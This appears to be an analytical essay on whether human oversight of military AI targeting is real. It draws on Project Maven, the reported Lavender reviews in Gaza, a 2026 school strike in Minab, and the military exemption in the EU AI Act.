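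The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. The system now combines satellite images, video and other intelligence on a map, and its software marks likely vehicles, weapons or buildings. Signorelli distinguishes predictive systems like this from language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A predictive system classifies its input; given an image, it returns a label and often a probability. A language model writes text, and can summarise a hundred reports or propose an order in which to attack a list of sites.

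His main argument is that when speed matters most, humans are almost in the machine's way. Software meant to support decisions then risks making them, with soldiers and officers only certifying the result.

He thinks language models make this worse. He quotes a comparison in which Maven's interface forces users to inspect and interpret the data on the map themselves, whereas the results of generative models are easier to obtain and harder to verify. An officer looking at a marked building on a satellite image can at least see whether it resembles a depot, but a well-written paragraph recommending an attack on the depot shows only the conclusion. To check it, the officer has to go back to the reports behind it, which takes the time the model was supposed to save. Links to each source would help only if someone had time to open them.

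The best-known evidence for the argument about speed comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. He reported that they did this even though they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed the account. If it is accurate, officers can approve targets with almost no review even when the software is not a language model, and the pressure to approve more targets matters more than the type of software.

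### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a harder test of the argument. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

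A total of a thousand targets a day is not enough to establish whether anyone was checking them without knowing how many people were involved, how long they spent and how often they rejected what the system proposed. The total works out to one target every 86 seconds, but if fifty officers shared the work around the clock, each would have had more than an hour per target.

The reported causes partly fit Signorelli's argument. He would expect ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI when speed comes first. Outdated intelligence is different, because a map displays an old label as clearly as a new one, and an officer who inspects it carefully will still be wrong. Signorelli therefore gives Maven slightly too much credit when he contrasts maps with generated answers.

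This kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA picked the wrong building using old maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. This happened even though people chose far fewer targets a day at the time. In Minab, AI may have made the same failure more likely, or it may have been in use without contributing to it.

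Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Even if that is true, Signorelli's concern remains, because he is worried about what officers do with software that works as designed. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). Signorelli already assumes that a human gives the final approval. He asks whether that approval involves any judgement, and Amodei can't answer that if he doesn't know whether Claude was used.

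### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act, which sets duties according to risk, contains a rule against almost exactly this danger. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and that they remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

But Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If an army and a police force use the same program, the Act can cover the police's use of it but not the army's. The Act therefore doesn't cover the uses Signorelli describes, and it wouldn't have applied to American strikes on Iran anyway.

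Even civilians will have to wait for some of the AI Act's protections. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed in May 2026 to change the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026), and Parliament adopted the changes in June, according to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law. In July, DLA Piper wrote in *Diritto intelligente* (2026) that it expected the duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, to be postponed to December 2027. Transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026.

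No article by Signorelli on the EU's AI Act seems to be openly available, so his view of it is unclear. Digital Conflicts is a poor guide to his view, since most of its material comes from Frediani's Italian newsletter. In a November 2024 issue of that newsletter, Frediani recommended the first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI to anyone working on AI governance. He also wrote the article in that issue predicting that Donald Trump would revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump did on his first day back in office.

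Outside the EU, military AI has few rules of its own. *L'Intelligenza Artificiale va alla guerra*, an Italian journal article on the ties between big technology companies and the American military, describes autonomous weapons as being developed "outside of any regulation". This is an overstatement, since the laws of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, apply to every weapon. Governments also agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). They have two years and have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Even binding rules might not cover the practice that worries Signorelli, in which an officer approves every strike but checks little, because a system that needs this approval is not autonomous on paper.
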